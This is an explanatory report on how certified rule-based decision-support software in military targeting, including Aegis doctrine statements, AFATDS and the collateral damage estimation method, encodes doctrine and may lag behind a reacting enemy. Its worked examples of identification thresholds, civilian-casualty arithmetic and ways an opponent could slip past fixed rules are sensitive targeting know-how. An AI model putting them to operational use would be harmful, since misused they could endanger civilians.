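# How certified rule-based decision-support software shapes military doctrine and adaptation

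## What decision-support software, doctrine and certification are

Armed forces use software called decision-support systems to help people choose targets and weapons and estimate how many civilians an attack is likely to hurt. These systems classify, rank, estimate or recommend, but formally leave the decision to a person. They go back to the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the early ones as intricate decision trees to which developers gradually added more expert knowledge.

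Much of that knowledge consists of beliefs about behaviour, such as how an attacking aircraft flies, whether friendly pilots keep their equipment set correctly, or when a market is crowded. Someone turns each belief into a condition, a threshold or a row in a table. Once an authority approves the software, many people may rely on the belief without having seen it. It is an open question whether rules approved in this way make a force more reliable, slower to adapt, or both.

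### Doctrine and rules of engagement

Doctrine is a military's official, taught account of how it fights. Jackson (2013), in *The Roots of Military Doctrine*, calls it the most visible expression of a military's "belief system". He counts only what an institution has formally accepted, so Sun Tzu's writings are not doctrine until an army adopts them. The official American definition says doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgment in application", which Jackson finds "seemingly paradoxical". In *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on choosing and attacking targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to follow its doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require something else.

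In the foreword to Jackson's book, Colonel Thomas Hanson retells a US Army fable from the 1980s, in which a Soviet general complains that nobody can plan against the Americans because they don't follow their own doctrine. Hanson worries that too many officers don't know the manuals. The fable also implies that doctrine written into software would be easier for an enemy to plan against, because operators can't set aside a program's threshold on the spot, as officers can with a manual, unless the designers gave them a way around it.

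Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, and against whom, a force may use its weapons. According to the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), some countries treat them as guidance and others as lawful commands, but nobody uses them to assign missions or give tactical instructions. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), by American military lawyers, traces them to political objectives and the limits of the mission as well as to law. They can therefore be stricter than the law of armed conflict, though not more permissive. Cole and colleagues mention governments that accept less harm to civilians than that law would allow. The explainer *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) notes that the law binds American forces whatever their rules of engagement allow.

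An air-defence crew needs both doctrine and rules of engagement. It learns from doctrine how to place its radars and what an attacking aircraft usually does. The rules of engagement determine whether it may fire at an unidentified aircraft at a given time. They can also change faster than doctrine. The revision of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) began in February 2018 with a questionnaire to users, and the new edition came out in November 2021. A commander who wants a new rule of engagement sends a request up the chain of command, and Cole and colleagues provide the message format for it. But rules of engagement can also stay in force for years. The standing American rules that underlie such requests dated from June 2005 and were still current when the *Operational Law Handbook* appeared fifteen years later.

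### One targeting decision, step by step

Suppose a surveillance drone picks up a truck at the edge of a town, and the truck may be carrying a missile launcher. American doctrine prescribes six steps for unplanned targets like this one: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO's version adds "exploit" before "assess".

*Find.* The drone was looking there because staff officers had marked the area in advance, partly from a model of the enemy's habits. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) calls such a model an "adversary template", which can be based on "known or postulated" methods of operation. The search therefore depends on an assumption about the enemy before any sensor reports. Once the truck appears, the staff search databases, partly by automated query, and decide what to do with it. They may pursue it at once, pass it to slower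 planning, drop it, keep looking, or enter it on the no-strike list, which records places and objects that law or orders protect.

*Identify.* Identifying the target is most of what doctrine means by "fix". People and machines combine what they can see with electronic emissions and, for aircraft, with identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically. Software represents each moving object as a track, with a position, speed, height and assigned identity, and can propose the identity. If the sensors lose the truck, the team will probably have to fix it again.

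NATO allies have disagreed about how to treat an object when it is unclear whether it is a military target. Under the NATO text, a normally civilian object is presumed not to be contributing to military action when there is doubt. The United States refused to accept that sentence in 2021. In a reservation printed at the front of the same document, it said that customary law contains no such presumption, and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. A program must also handle doubtful objects, so its designers choose between positions like these, whether or not they realize it.

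Collateral damage estimation is the set procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects before a strike. NATO defines the result as an "approximation". Most of the estimate comes from software and tables.

Planners call choosing a weapon *weaponeering*. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, automated programs use approved data on weapons, delivery and accuracy to find the pairing of weapon and aircraft that meets the objective with the smallest force. A smaller bomb changes the harm estimate, so staff may choose a weapon and estimate harm more than once.

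In the approval step, staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, and a person with the authority to approve the attack does so or refuses. Software sends that person the file, including the numbers from the earlier steps, but does not formally decide anything.

After the strike order goes out, the crew keeps checking the target's identity during the attack. Analysts then estimate the damage. If they file their reports in machine-readable form, the reports can automatically update the databases used for the next round of targeting, which could also be affected by any errors in them.

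When one aircraft can both find and attack a target, the Joint Chiefs allow the steps to run together, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". In their manual, they call the software "decision support technology" and note that, as of 2018, no single tool automated the whole process. They also warn against relying on automation for expertise. For example, a program can pass a weather forecast straight to a planner who does not know how good it is or whether it has expired.

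### Who decides, and who wrote the rule

An autonomous weapon differs from a decision-support system in what happens after somebody switches it on. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the common definition: once activated, it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Side by side:

- Decision-support system: the screen shows "probable missile, recommend engaging". An officer fires, or doesn't.
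- Autonomous weapon: a crew activates the launcher and steps back. The launcher picks out the missile and fires.

The line between supporting a decision and making it is less clear than the definitions suggest. An officer with eight seconds and one recommendation makes the decision only in a limited sense. Nadibaidze and colleagues also caution that calling the software "support" assumes that it helps.

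Decision-support software also differs in where its behaviour comes from. In a rule-based system, it comes from conditions, thresholds and tables that people wrote down. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. In a learned model, the behaviour comes from training on data.

- Rule-based system: if a track is faster than one written value, dives more steeply than another and gives no IFF reply, label it a missile.
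- Learned model: developers train the program on thousands of labelled recordings. It labels a new track by how closely that track resembles the missiles among them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets out the trade-off in its introductory observations to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. A rule-based system always gives the same output for the same input, so people can predict and explain it, but it works poorly in situations whose variables nobody could encode. The contrast with learned models is a little too sharp on repeatability, because a learned model can be just as repeatable once its developers freeze it. However, a learned model has no written conditions that an inspector can read and dispute. Both kinds of system contain assumptions, but a person put them into the rule-based system, so someone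 could at least inspect them.

Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military software often fails against another, and that debates about "AI" in general go wrong for this reason. The point holds for written rules, since complaints about opaque, unpredictable machines mostly do not apply to them. Written rules typically fail by doing exactly what their writers intended in a situation the writers had not considered.

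### Certification

Certification here means any formal approval that software, data or an operator meets a stated standard. Three terms that recur in certification are easy to confuse.

Verification is checking that software meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specified behaviour fits the real situations in which the software is meant to be used. AcqNotes' *Verification, Validation and Accreditation* reproduces the American definition of validation, which concerns how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". Accreditation is an authority's decision that a tool or table may be used for a named purpose.

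If the missile rule's speed threshold is 200 metres per second, verification means feeding in one track at 199 and another at 201 and checking whether the label changes. Validation is harder, because someone has to find out whether missiles in a future war will fly faster than the threshold, and whether friendly aircraft will sometimes exceed it too. An accrediting authority might then clear the rule for defending airfields against two named types of missile. A system's approved conditions are the threats, settings and uses for which it has been tested and cleared.

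The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.61* (2009) required verification and validation throughout the life of any model or simulation that supports its decisions, and accreditation "for an intended use". A new edition, *DoDI 5000.61* (2024), replaced it and covers the associated data as well as the models. Live weapon software has separate approval procedures, but the ideas of verification, validation and accreditation apply there too.

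Verification remains good as long as nobody changes the code, but validation can lapse even then, because it depends on what other people do.

### Risk, and an opponent who reacts

Decision theorists separate risk from a deeper kind of uncertainty, a distinction usually traced to the economist Frank Knight. Under risk, the possible events and their odds are known. Suppose trials show that 2 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to answer the IFF question because of faulty equipment. Over 1,000 friendly flights a commander should expect about 20 silent aircraft. If a second, independent check catches 95 per cent of those, one is left in danger:

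1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1

One may be too many, but the commander can see the figure, argue about it and add a third check. Approval procedures work best on problems like this, provided the checks are independent.

Under deeper uncertainty, the list of events is itself incomplete. The opponent may do something nobody listed, so the table has no row for it and there are no trials from which to estimate its odds.

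Bad weather can also surprise a force and blind its sensors, but unlike an enemy, it does not change in response to a rule. If only weather causes errors, the rule's error rate, meaning the share of cases it labels wrongly, is roughly fixed for a given place and season, and more trials measure it better. Against an opponent who can react, the error rate also depends on how the opponent responds to the rule. For example, if a rule counts nothing slower than 200 metres per second as a missile, the opponent has a reason to build one that flies at 190. Trials held before the opponent makes that change, however many there are, sample only its earlier behaviour.

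The ICRC observes that adversaries act in "deliberately unpredictable and deceptive ways that quickly render training data obsolete". It was writing about learned models, but the reasoning seems to apply to written thresholds too, since a threshold is also a summary of past behavior.

Not every rule is fragile. An opponent has to discover the rule, or find its limits by accident, and then have the means to act differently. Rules based on physical limits should last longer than rules based on habit, because a ballistic missile cannot choose its path as freely as a truck driver can. Civilians also change their behavior in response to war, though without intending to deceive. When they flee or move into a school, estimates of who is in which building become outdated.

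Revision lag is the time between a change in the adversary's behaviour and the fielding of rules that fit it. It is the most direct measure of whether approved rules slow a force down, but it has to be compared with the delay among crews working without software, who also take time to notice that an enemy has changed. Reliability is judged separately, by whether the software leads to fewer errors than people make unaided under the approved conditions. A rule could easily be reliable in this sense and still have a long revision lag. It gives exhausted and fresh crews the same answer, which prevents many individual mistakes, but when its assumption fails, it gives every crew the same wrong answer until somebody rewrites it.

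## How doctrine is written into weapon-control software

How quickly someone can change a bad rule depends on where it is in the software. Developers build some rules into the program, and nobody aboard a ship can change them. The crew enters other rules at a console before sailing. The US Navy's Aegis combat system has both kinds.

Aegis connects a warship's radar to its weapons. The Navy first fielded it in 1983, and more than eighty American warships carried it by the time Scharre (2018) described it in *Army of None*. A computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons. The crew sets its behavior with doctrine statements, rules that determine how Aegis identifies tracks and how far it may act against them without human involvement. Sailors often call these rules "doctrine", but they are closer to one captain's plan for one voyage, written in a form a computer can apply,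 than to doctrine in the usual sense.

### From an instruction to a doctrine statement

A doctrine statement has an "if" part and a "then" part. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, lists what the "if" part can test, drawing on a 1987 article by the engineer John Gersh:

- where the track is (range, bearing, altitude, coordinates)
- how it is moving (course, speed, inbound or outbound, how close it will pass)
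- the identity it already has
- its reply to the IFF question
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water

Suppose a captain wants the ship to defend itself against cruise missiles from the coast to the north. The computer has no field for "attacking" or "cruise missile from the coast", so somebody has to restate the instruction using the fields it does have. With invented numbers, the doctrine statement might be: in the air, bearing between 315 and 45 degrees, below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres per second, inbound, no friendly IFF reply. The captain is worried about an enemy's intent, but the statement tests only position, movement and IFF reply. It selects the right targets as long as enemy missiles behave as the crew expects and nothing harmless behaves the same way.

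The "then" part of a doctrine statement can assign an identity or allow a step towards firing. A statement can also test identity, so a wrong label from one could satisfy the conditions of another. According to Montgomery, doctrine statements also direct the radar to concentrate on particular sectors. A crew that guesses wrongly about where missiles will come from might therefore detect them later and respond to them wrongly.

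Crews base these choices on intelligence about the region they are sailing to. A destroyer in the Western Pacific may carry different doctrine statements from one in the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. Montgomery adds that crews should update the statements whenever the ship moves to a new region. In principle, crews can therefore update Aegis quickly for anything they can express in those fields, provided somebody has noticed that the threat has changed.

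### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

Aegis has four settings for engaging a track. Scharre learned how they work from Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre at the time.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track and supports the crew's work | Works through the engagement and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Makes the final decision and fires |
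| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Must still take a positive action before firing |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the conditions | Can stop the engagement, but need not approve it |

A captain can choose different settings for different threats. One doctrine statement can put aircraft under Auto SM while another puts cruise missiles, which give less warning, under Auto-Special.

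Aegis is, at least formally, a decision-support system in the first three settings, but in Auto-Special it is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. The hardware and crew are the same in both cases, and only the doctrine statements the captain has activated differ. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) prefer to call such systems "human-supervised" and count at least 30 countries that had or were developing one. They concede that the supervisors may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement, though they can stop the next one.

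Galluch's sailors demonstrated the settings on a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute from start to launch, and Semi-Auto took less than half as long. In Auto-Special, the missile launched within a few seconds of the crew enabling the weapons. The crew does this with a physical key, part of the Fire Inhibit Switch. No voltage reaches the launchers unless someone has inserted the key and turned it to green, regardless of the software's output. During the Auto-Special demonstration, an officer kept a hand on the key and turned it back to red as soon as the missile had launched. The crew then destroyed a second missile in flight to demonstrate that they could do so.

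Scharre admires this caution, but Montgomery, a Navy commander herself, thinks it could sink a ship. Her paper opens with an invented attack on the destroyer *Nitze* in the South China Sea. When the alarm sounds, the key is off, the system needs permission to fire, and the crew has less than five seconds left. The arithmetic behind the scenario is sound. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so a manual engagement lasting 40 seconds has to begin when the missile is at least 40 kilometres away. At that distance, a missile flying low may still be below the radar's horizon.

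The two accounts are closer than they look. Galluch accepts that manual control works against one or two threats but fails when a watch of ten or twelve people faces many at once. He and Montgomery still disagree about how to set the system on a tense day before anyone has fired. Galluch was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with no weapons doctrine statements active, as long as they were ready, but Montgomery doubts there will be time to activate them.

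In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, said that the system could in theory always have operated fully autonomously, and that the limit is how far crews trust it. He expected crews to rely increasingly on "command by negation", in which the system proceeds unless a person objects. Newer versions show probabilities or the reasons behind a choice to help crews decide when to object. Calabrese was describing a product his company sells, but he and Montgomery make the same point about shrinking timelines.

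### Who may change a doctrine statement

Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts the doctrine statements, which the captain then approves. Only the captain may activate those that control weapons, unless the captain delegates that power in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the ship's combat information centre. *Battle Orders*, a Navy training slide, prompts future captains to decide how much freedom that officer will have to release weapons. It also warns them that the tactical manual for their class of ship won't match their own ship exactly.

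A crew needs to know what its combat system can do before writing sensible rules for it. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, requires the manuals to explain the "doctrine management function", through which sailors adjust the system's automated reactions. One volume must give sailors information useful for developing their ship's own rules, including the limits of each operating mode.

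When the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew turns the key to red or removes it, then activates the doctrine statements to see whether anything nearby would make the system fire. This small, local test is valuable because it can safely reveal a rule that would make the system classify airliners on a busy route as "hostile" and fire on them. But it covers only peacetime traffic, so it can't reveal a rule that would miss an enemy missile.

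Scharre contrasts Aegis with the Army's Patriot air-defence system as it was in 2003, when operators chose among a handful of modes whose rules other people had written years earlier. He argues that Aegis captures the captain's intent, whereas Patriot embodied the intent of its designers and testers. The contrast seems fair about who wrote the rules, but Aegis crews may not always know how their own rules will interact.

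*Next Generation Combat Systems* (Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues, 2005), a paper by engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, proposed extending the Aegis approach with rules that could send alerts, make recommendations or even alter other rules. It also warned that working out what a system will do "if I leave it alone" was already "not a trivial exercise". Aegis operators similarly told Montgomery that they distrusted the automatic settings, partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interact.

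Part of the difficulty is that 20 doctrine statements, each switched on or off separately, allow 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, which is more than any crew can test. Galluch therefore grouped the statements into packages. One package is for ordinary conditions, when there is time to examine each track, and another is for saturation, when too many missiles arrive for people to handle. A crew can test how the rules in each package overlap and then activate the package with a single button. This probably works well if the captain uses the packages as tested. The crew loses some of the assurance that testing provides if it activates individual statements during a fight, which Aegis also allows.

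### Artillery: ranking targets and pairing weapons

The US Army's Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) helps staff manage requests for artillery fire. Observers and radars may report dozens of targets in an hour, more than the guns can attack at once. AFATDS ranks the requests and recommends which unit should fire, with what ammunition and how many rounds.

The software's rules start as staff documents. Under Army doctrine, the commander's staff prepares a list of the targets whose loss would hurt the enemy most, standards for how accurate and recent a report must be, and a table that says when and how to attack each kind of target. Staff enter this guidance into AFATDS, where it becomes ranks, cut-offs and preferred pairings of weapon and target. They can also set points at which the software must wait for a person to review a mission.

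An invented calculation shows what happens to a commander's judgement on the way. Suppose the software scores each request out of 100, with 60 per cent of the score for the type of target and 40 per cent for the priority of the unit asking. A low-priority unit reports a rocket launcher, and a high-priority unit reports a mortar:

Launcher: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62

Mortar: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70

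The mortar comes first. If the staff change the weights to 70 and 30 per cent, the launcher comes first instead, with a score of 69 to the mortar's 65. The commander may have said only that launchers matter most and that the lead battalion has priority. Those instructions conflict here, and whoever entered the weights settled the conflict, perhaps without noticing it.

A recency standard depends on an assumption about the enemy. Staff who treat reports on mortars as current for 30 minutes, for example, are assuming that mortar crews stay in place for about that long. If the crews instead fired and moved within five minutes, the software would keep recommending attacks on empty ground until somebody shortened the limit. AFATDS staff can change the limit themselves, so most of the delay would be the time they took to notice the problem.

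### A rule with four conditions

The following rule is also invented, and is much simpler than anything in service. An air-defence unit has an instruction to treat aircraft as hostile if they appear to be attacking and are not known to be friendly. A programmer might write it like this:

IF speed is above 200 metres per second
AND rate of descent is above 30 metres per second
AND there is no valid IFF reply
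AND position is outside the safe corridor
THEN label the track hostile

The safe corridor is a strip of airspace the force has set aside for its own aircraft. Each line depends on a belief about how people and machines behave.

| Condition | What it assumes | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attackers fly fast | An armed drone flies at 50 metres per second |
| Descent | Attackers dive at their targets | A cruise missile approaches level, just above the ground |
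| No IFF reply | Friendly aircraft carry working equipment with the right codes | A friendly jet's transponder fails |
| Outside corridor | Friendly pilots know the corridor and can stay in it | A pilot leaves it to avoid a storm |

A friendly jet with battle damage might return at 230 metres per second, descending at 40 metres per second, silent and off course because its electrics have failed. It would meet all four conditions, so the software would label it hostile. A real cruise missile approaching in level flight at 250 metres per second would fail the descent condition, so the rule would never label it hostile. Verification would find nothing wrong in either case.

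Joining the four conditions with AND keeps false alarms down but misses any attacker that doesn't meet all of them. Requiring any three of the four would catch the cruise missile, but it would also flag an airliner flying at 250 metres per second that had strayed from its route with a faulty transponder. No setting removes both errors, so somebody has to decide which is worse. A commander would recognize that choice as a decision about risk to the unit and to other people, although in a decision-support system it looks like a detail of logic.

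Four conditions also look safer than they are. Suppose that at any moment half of friendly aircraft are above the speed limit, 10 per cent are descending steeply, 2 per cent are silent and 5 per cent are outside the corridor. If these are independent, the share that the rule wrongly labels hostile is:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

But the same electrical fault can silence the transponder and disable the navigation equipment. If half of the silent aircraft are also outside the corridor, the last figure rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and the error rate rises tenfold to 1 in 2,000. A designer who estimates each condition separately will miss cases like the damaged jet, where one fault causes both.

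### What is fixed, what is a default and what a crew can alter

A crew that understood all of this could correct only some of it. In the invented rule, the program determines which properties of a track the rule can test and how it calculates the rate of descent from successive radar readings. It also requires all four conditions to hold. The crew can't change any of these. The values 200 and 30 are default settings that a crew with permission could change, though it may have little reason to unless something has gone wrong. The crew must be able to change the corridor's coordinates, since a force may redraw its corridors every day.

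Aegis has a similar division. Its program fixes the properties that a doctrine statement can test and the levels of automation it can grant. Lockheed Martin draws the software for many classes of ship, including Coast Guard cutters and destroyers, from one shared library and can turn functions on or off for each class. Crews don't control that choice. The default is usually manual operation, which the Navy's specification for manuals also treats as the basic mode, with the others as alternates. Crews hold the key and can write, combine and switch doctrine statements.

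The most durable assumptions are therefore those built into the list of things the software can represent. If no field records that a track took off from a civilian airport, no captain can write a doctrine statement that uses that fact, even if it is obviously important. The crew can still act on it by hand if there is time.

### Moving rules out of the program

Changing the fixed part used to be risky as well as slow. *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture* (Norcutt, 2001) describes how the Navy's older combat programs grew from the 1960s onwards, as programmers added functions to one central program and patched the links between them. By 1991 it was very hard to improve one function without unexpectedly damaging another. Norcutt's team built a system for non-Aegis ships in which each function did its own job and broadcast the results. Identification became a separate module, so engineers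 could change it with less risk of disrupting the weapons.

A rules engine is a program that reads its rules from a separate file, where they are written in a fairly readable form. It compares the rules with the current facts and carries out whichever ones apply. Someone can lower the speed threshold from 200 to 180 by editing one line of the file, without changing the engine.

*Combat System Application of Change‐Tolerant Technology* (2008), an article in the *Naval Engineers Journal*, examined this approach for automated decisions in two Navy combat systems. Its premise was that major military systems stay in service for decades while threats, politics and commercial technology keep changing, so the demands on the software keep growing. The article also proposed changes to the engineering process, since a system with replaceable rules has to be developed and maintained differently. Those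 changes matter as much as the replaceable rules, because a rules engine makes a change faster to enter but somebody still has to find out whether the new rule is right. A rule also can't test a property that the sensors don't record.

### Sanders's proposal for rules of engagement

*Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant commander, applied the same idea to rules of engagement. Sanders argued that ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to check each engagement against the rules, so a computer should do the checking and people should step in only to override it. Sanders designed the system but did not build it, and wrote that further research would have to determine whether anyone reasonably could.

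The design adds a rules-of-engagement unit to the battle-management software. The unit contains a set of rules, an inference engine to apply them, and a store of knowledge about sensors, weapons and chains of command. It takes data about a possible missile and returns "shoot", "don't shoot" or "wait".

The unit can reason by forward chaining. It starts from the available facts, applies every rule that fits, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it reaches an answer. (Backward chaining, which Sanders also wanted, starts from a possible answer and looks for facts to support it.) Sanders's first sample rule is to shoot if three sources provide intercept data. Suppose two radars are following a missile. The rule doesn't apply yet, so the engine tries a variant that accepts two sources if an authorized operator has overridden the requirement for a third. No one has, so the answer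 is "don't shoot". Then a satellite reports the same missile. The engine adds the report to its facts, which now satisfy the first rule.

Other sample rules require that the interceptor have at least an 80 per cent chance of success, that the last database update be no more than ten days old, and that the engagement take place a set distance from foreign airspace, such as 300 miles. A final rule allows the shot only if senior leaders have not overridden the system. An operator can therefore permit a shot on weaker evidence, and a superior can forbid one.

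Turning these sentences into code exposes problems that are easy to miss in English. In Sanders's table of sample rules, one rule leads to "shoot" if there are three sources, and another leads to "shoot" if the missile's coordinates, time, speed and type are known. A program that copied the table literally would fire when either condition was met. Sanders calls the policies constraints, so he evidently meant them all to apply together. A human reader would probably assume this, but a programmer has to write it into the code.

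The 80 per cent rule makes sense if a better shot is coming. But at the last opportunity to fire, it would hold back an interceptor with a 79 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, and the warhead would get through. Sanders stresses that a single missile getting through could be disastrous, so he would presumably have wanted an exception, but the sample rules don't contain one.

Another rule permits firing if the missile shows the "normal capabilities, speed, flight pattern" recorded in the database. This presumably protects against firing at something that is not a missile. But an enemy can also make the unit hesitate by modifying a missile so that it flies abnormally. The ten-day rule is little help, because a database less than ten days old can still describe an older version of the missile.

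The overrides also rely on an operator having time to act, but the reason for automating is that time is short. Sanders repeats the software engineer David Parnas's 1985 warning that a missile-defence engagement would be too short for human intervention. If Parnas was right, the operator who is supposed to make up for a missing third source may have no time to do it.

Sanders wanted people to revise the rules without reprogramming the engine. Political leaders, commanders and lawyers would help write them in something close to ordinary English, software would translate them, and a maintainer would load them. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region, would have to approve them. The unit would also check for conflicts between rules. Sanders left open whether the system or a maintainer should resolve those conflicts, and whether the technology to do it automatically existed.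 If a conflict went unresolved, two approved rules could call for opposite actions against the same missile, and the outcome might depend on which rule the engine read first.

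## How civilian harm is estimated by certified rules and tables

American forces have long used written rules to estimate how many civilians a strike will hurt. An analyst can apply them with printed tables, a satellite photograph and a calculator, and software mainly makes the work faster. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), part of the CJCSI 3160.01 series of instructions, sets out the full procedure. The trade publication Defense Daily described a later edition as classified, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites an edition from July 2024. Students still learn the same five levels of analysis as in the 2015 edition, though the figures and thresholds may have changed.

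The method consists of five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon? Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them? If not, how many casualties are likely? Is that number excessive, or high enough that a more senior person must decide?

### The no-strike list

Staff draft a no-strike list for a country by searching the American intelligence database for the codes of protected types of facility. Every facility in the database has a code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital, 77612 for a mosque and 49640 for a nursery school. The most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Homes, markets, stadiums, banks and most power stations are in a second category and lose protection more easily. The Defense Intelligence Agency checks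 entries for mistakes such as duplicate names and wrong coordinates, and the commander responsible for the region approves the list.

The list is probably least complete in small places. When nothing else sets the order of work, the Joint Chiefs tell staff to begin with the national capital, then regional capitals, then cities by size, which leaves a village clinic until last. Analysts must therefore look for unlisted buildings on recent images, which should be no more than 90 days old. A commander can extend that limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change.

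Buildings can also lose their protection. If fighters store weapons in a school, staff add a second, "hostile" code to its record, and the commander may then approve an attack. Troops under fire from the building do not have to wait for the record to be updated. The Joint Chiefs recommend periodic reviews in case the building is used as a school again. If there is no sign of this after 12 months, staff should work to remove the civilian entry from the database.

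### Confirming the target

The analyst who estimates civilian harm must check that someone else has positively identified the target. The process stops without that identification, or without confirmation that the rules of engagement permit the attack.

This limits what the later steps can achieve. The Joint Chiefs say in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The calculations mainly cover people near the target. They also cover people inside it if staff have marked the building as "dual-use" (serving both military and civilian purposes) or believe the enemy is using human shields there. If staff mistake a family home for a command post, an analyst can estimate the harm to the neighbours correctly and still leave out the family.

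### Radii and levels

The analyst then draws a circle around the target. Its size is the collateral effects radius, the distance within which a weapon poses more than an accepted risk. The radius combines the reach of the blast or fragments with two kinds of error: the bomb may miss its aimpoint, and the target may not be exactly where staff think it is. Suppose that 90 per cent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and that 90 per cent of the time the target's true position is within 8 metres of the recorded one. The method combines the two errors like this:

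√(6² + 8²) = 10 metres

If the circle contains nothing protected, the estimate is "low" and the attack may proceed under that level's restrictions. Otherwise the estimate is "high", and the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually allow a smaller circle.

| Level | Weapons considered | How the circle gets smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon | It doesn't: one large radius covers them all |
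| 2 | Guided weapons | Greater accuracy |
| 3 | One particular warhead and fuze | A smaller warhead, or a delayed fuze |
| 4 | One warhead, usually exploding underground or inside the target | The ground or the building absorbs fragments |
| 5 | The weapon already chosen | It doesn't: the analyst estimates casualties |

Some targets go to level 5 whatever the circle contains. They include dual-use buildings and plants that could release poisonous chemicals.

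A "low" estimate still allows some risk. In the first three levels, the accepted risk is a chance of up to 10 per cent that a standing, unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform suffers a serious wound. If 20 people stood just outside the circle, each with a 5 per cent chance of a serious wound, one such wound would be expected:

20 × 0.05 = 1

Level 4 instead measures damage to nearby buildings, accepting up to a 1 per cent chance of slight structural damage. It assumes that civilians are indoors and are hurt by collapsing structures and debris. The Joint Chiefs concede that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by blast, although operations had shown it to be a significant danger.

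Higher levels also have drawbacks for the attacker. A bomb that explodes underground may fail to destroy the target, and an approach direction that is safer for civilians may take the aircraft over enemy missiles. The commander has to weigh these risks against each other, and the method supplies only part of the information needed.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The target is a command post in a small building near a two-storey school. Each floor of the school measures 100 by 50 feet. The school's nearest wall is 25 metres from the aimpoint, so at least part of the school is inside the circle at every level. Even at level 4, where the radius is 40 metres, the circle covers half of the school.

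At level 5 the analyst uses this formula:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The affected floor area is half of 10,000 square feet, or 5,000. The table for this country lists 12 people per 1,000 square feet of a school by day and 0.4 by night. The casualty factor can only be 1.0 or 0.25. For a building, it is 1.0 if any part lies within the inner half of the radius, here 20 metres, and 0.25 otherwise. This school lies entirely outside the inner half, so its factor is 0.25.

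Day: 5 × 12 × 0.25 = 15

Night: 5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, rounded up to 1

Suppose the rules of engagement set a cut-off of five civilian casualties, and the estimate for a strike is above five by day but not at night. Under the 2015 edition, the result would be "5 Low" with the restriction "night attack only". The local commander could approve a night strike, but a daytime strike would need approval from someone more senior. If the night estimate were also above five, the result would be "5 High", which requires approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated that authority.

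The two-value casualty factor makes the estimate jump. If the school were six metres closer, the circle would cover about 70 per cent of it and the factor would be 1.0:

Day: 7 × 12 × 1.0 = 84

The estimate rises from 15 to 84, mostly because the wall has crossed the rule's 20-metre threshold. Real blast weakens gradually with distance. A coarse rule is easier to apply under pressure, but plotting the school a few metres off could change who has to approve the strike.

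The occupancy table could do more damage. Suppose the fighting has driven families from their homes and they now sleep in the school, 30 people to every 1,000 square feet. With the wall back at 25 metres, the night estimate should be:

5 × 30 × 0.25 = 37.5, rounded up to 38

Following the method then moves the attack to the hours when the school is fullest, even though the arithmetic is correct. The Joint Chiefs let analysts replace the table's figures with current observations of people's routines, known as "pattern of life". An analyst could find the families by watching from a drone for a few nights, but not from the table alone.

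### Who certifies what

Several organisations approve different parts of the estimate.

| Part | Who approves or checks it |
|---|---|
| No-strike list | The Defense Intelligence Agency checks entries and the regional commander approves the list |
| Radius tables | The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, a body the armed services share |
| Occupancy tables | Oak Ridge National Laboratory produces them, regional commands are responsible for them and the Joint Staff oversees them |
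| Software that calculates radii or the shielding effect of buildings | The same munitions group |
| Analysts | The Joint Targeting School or a school it accredits qualifies them, then their own unit certifies them |

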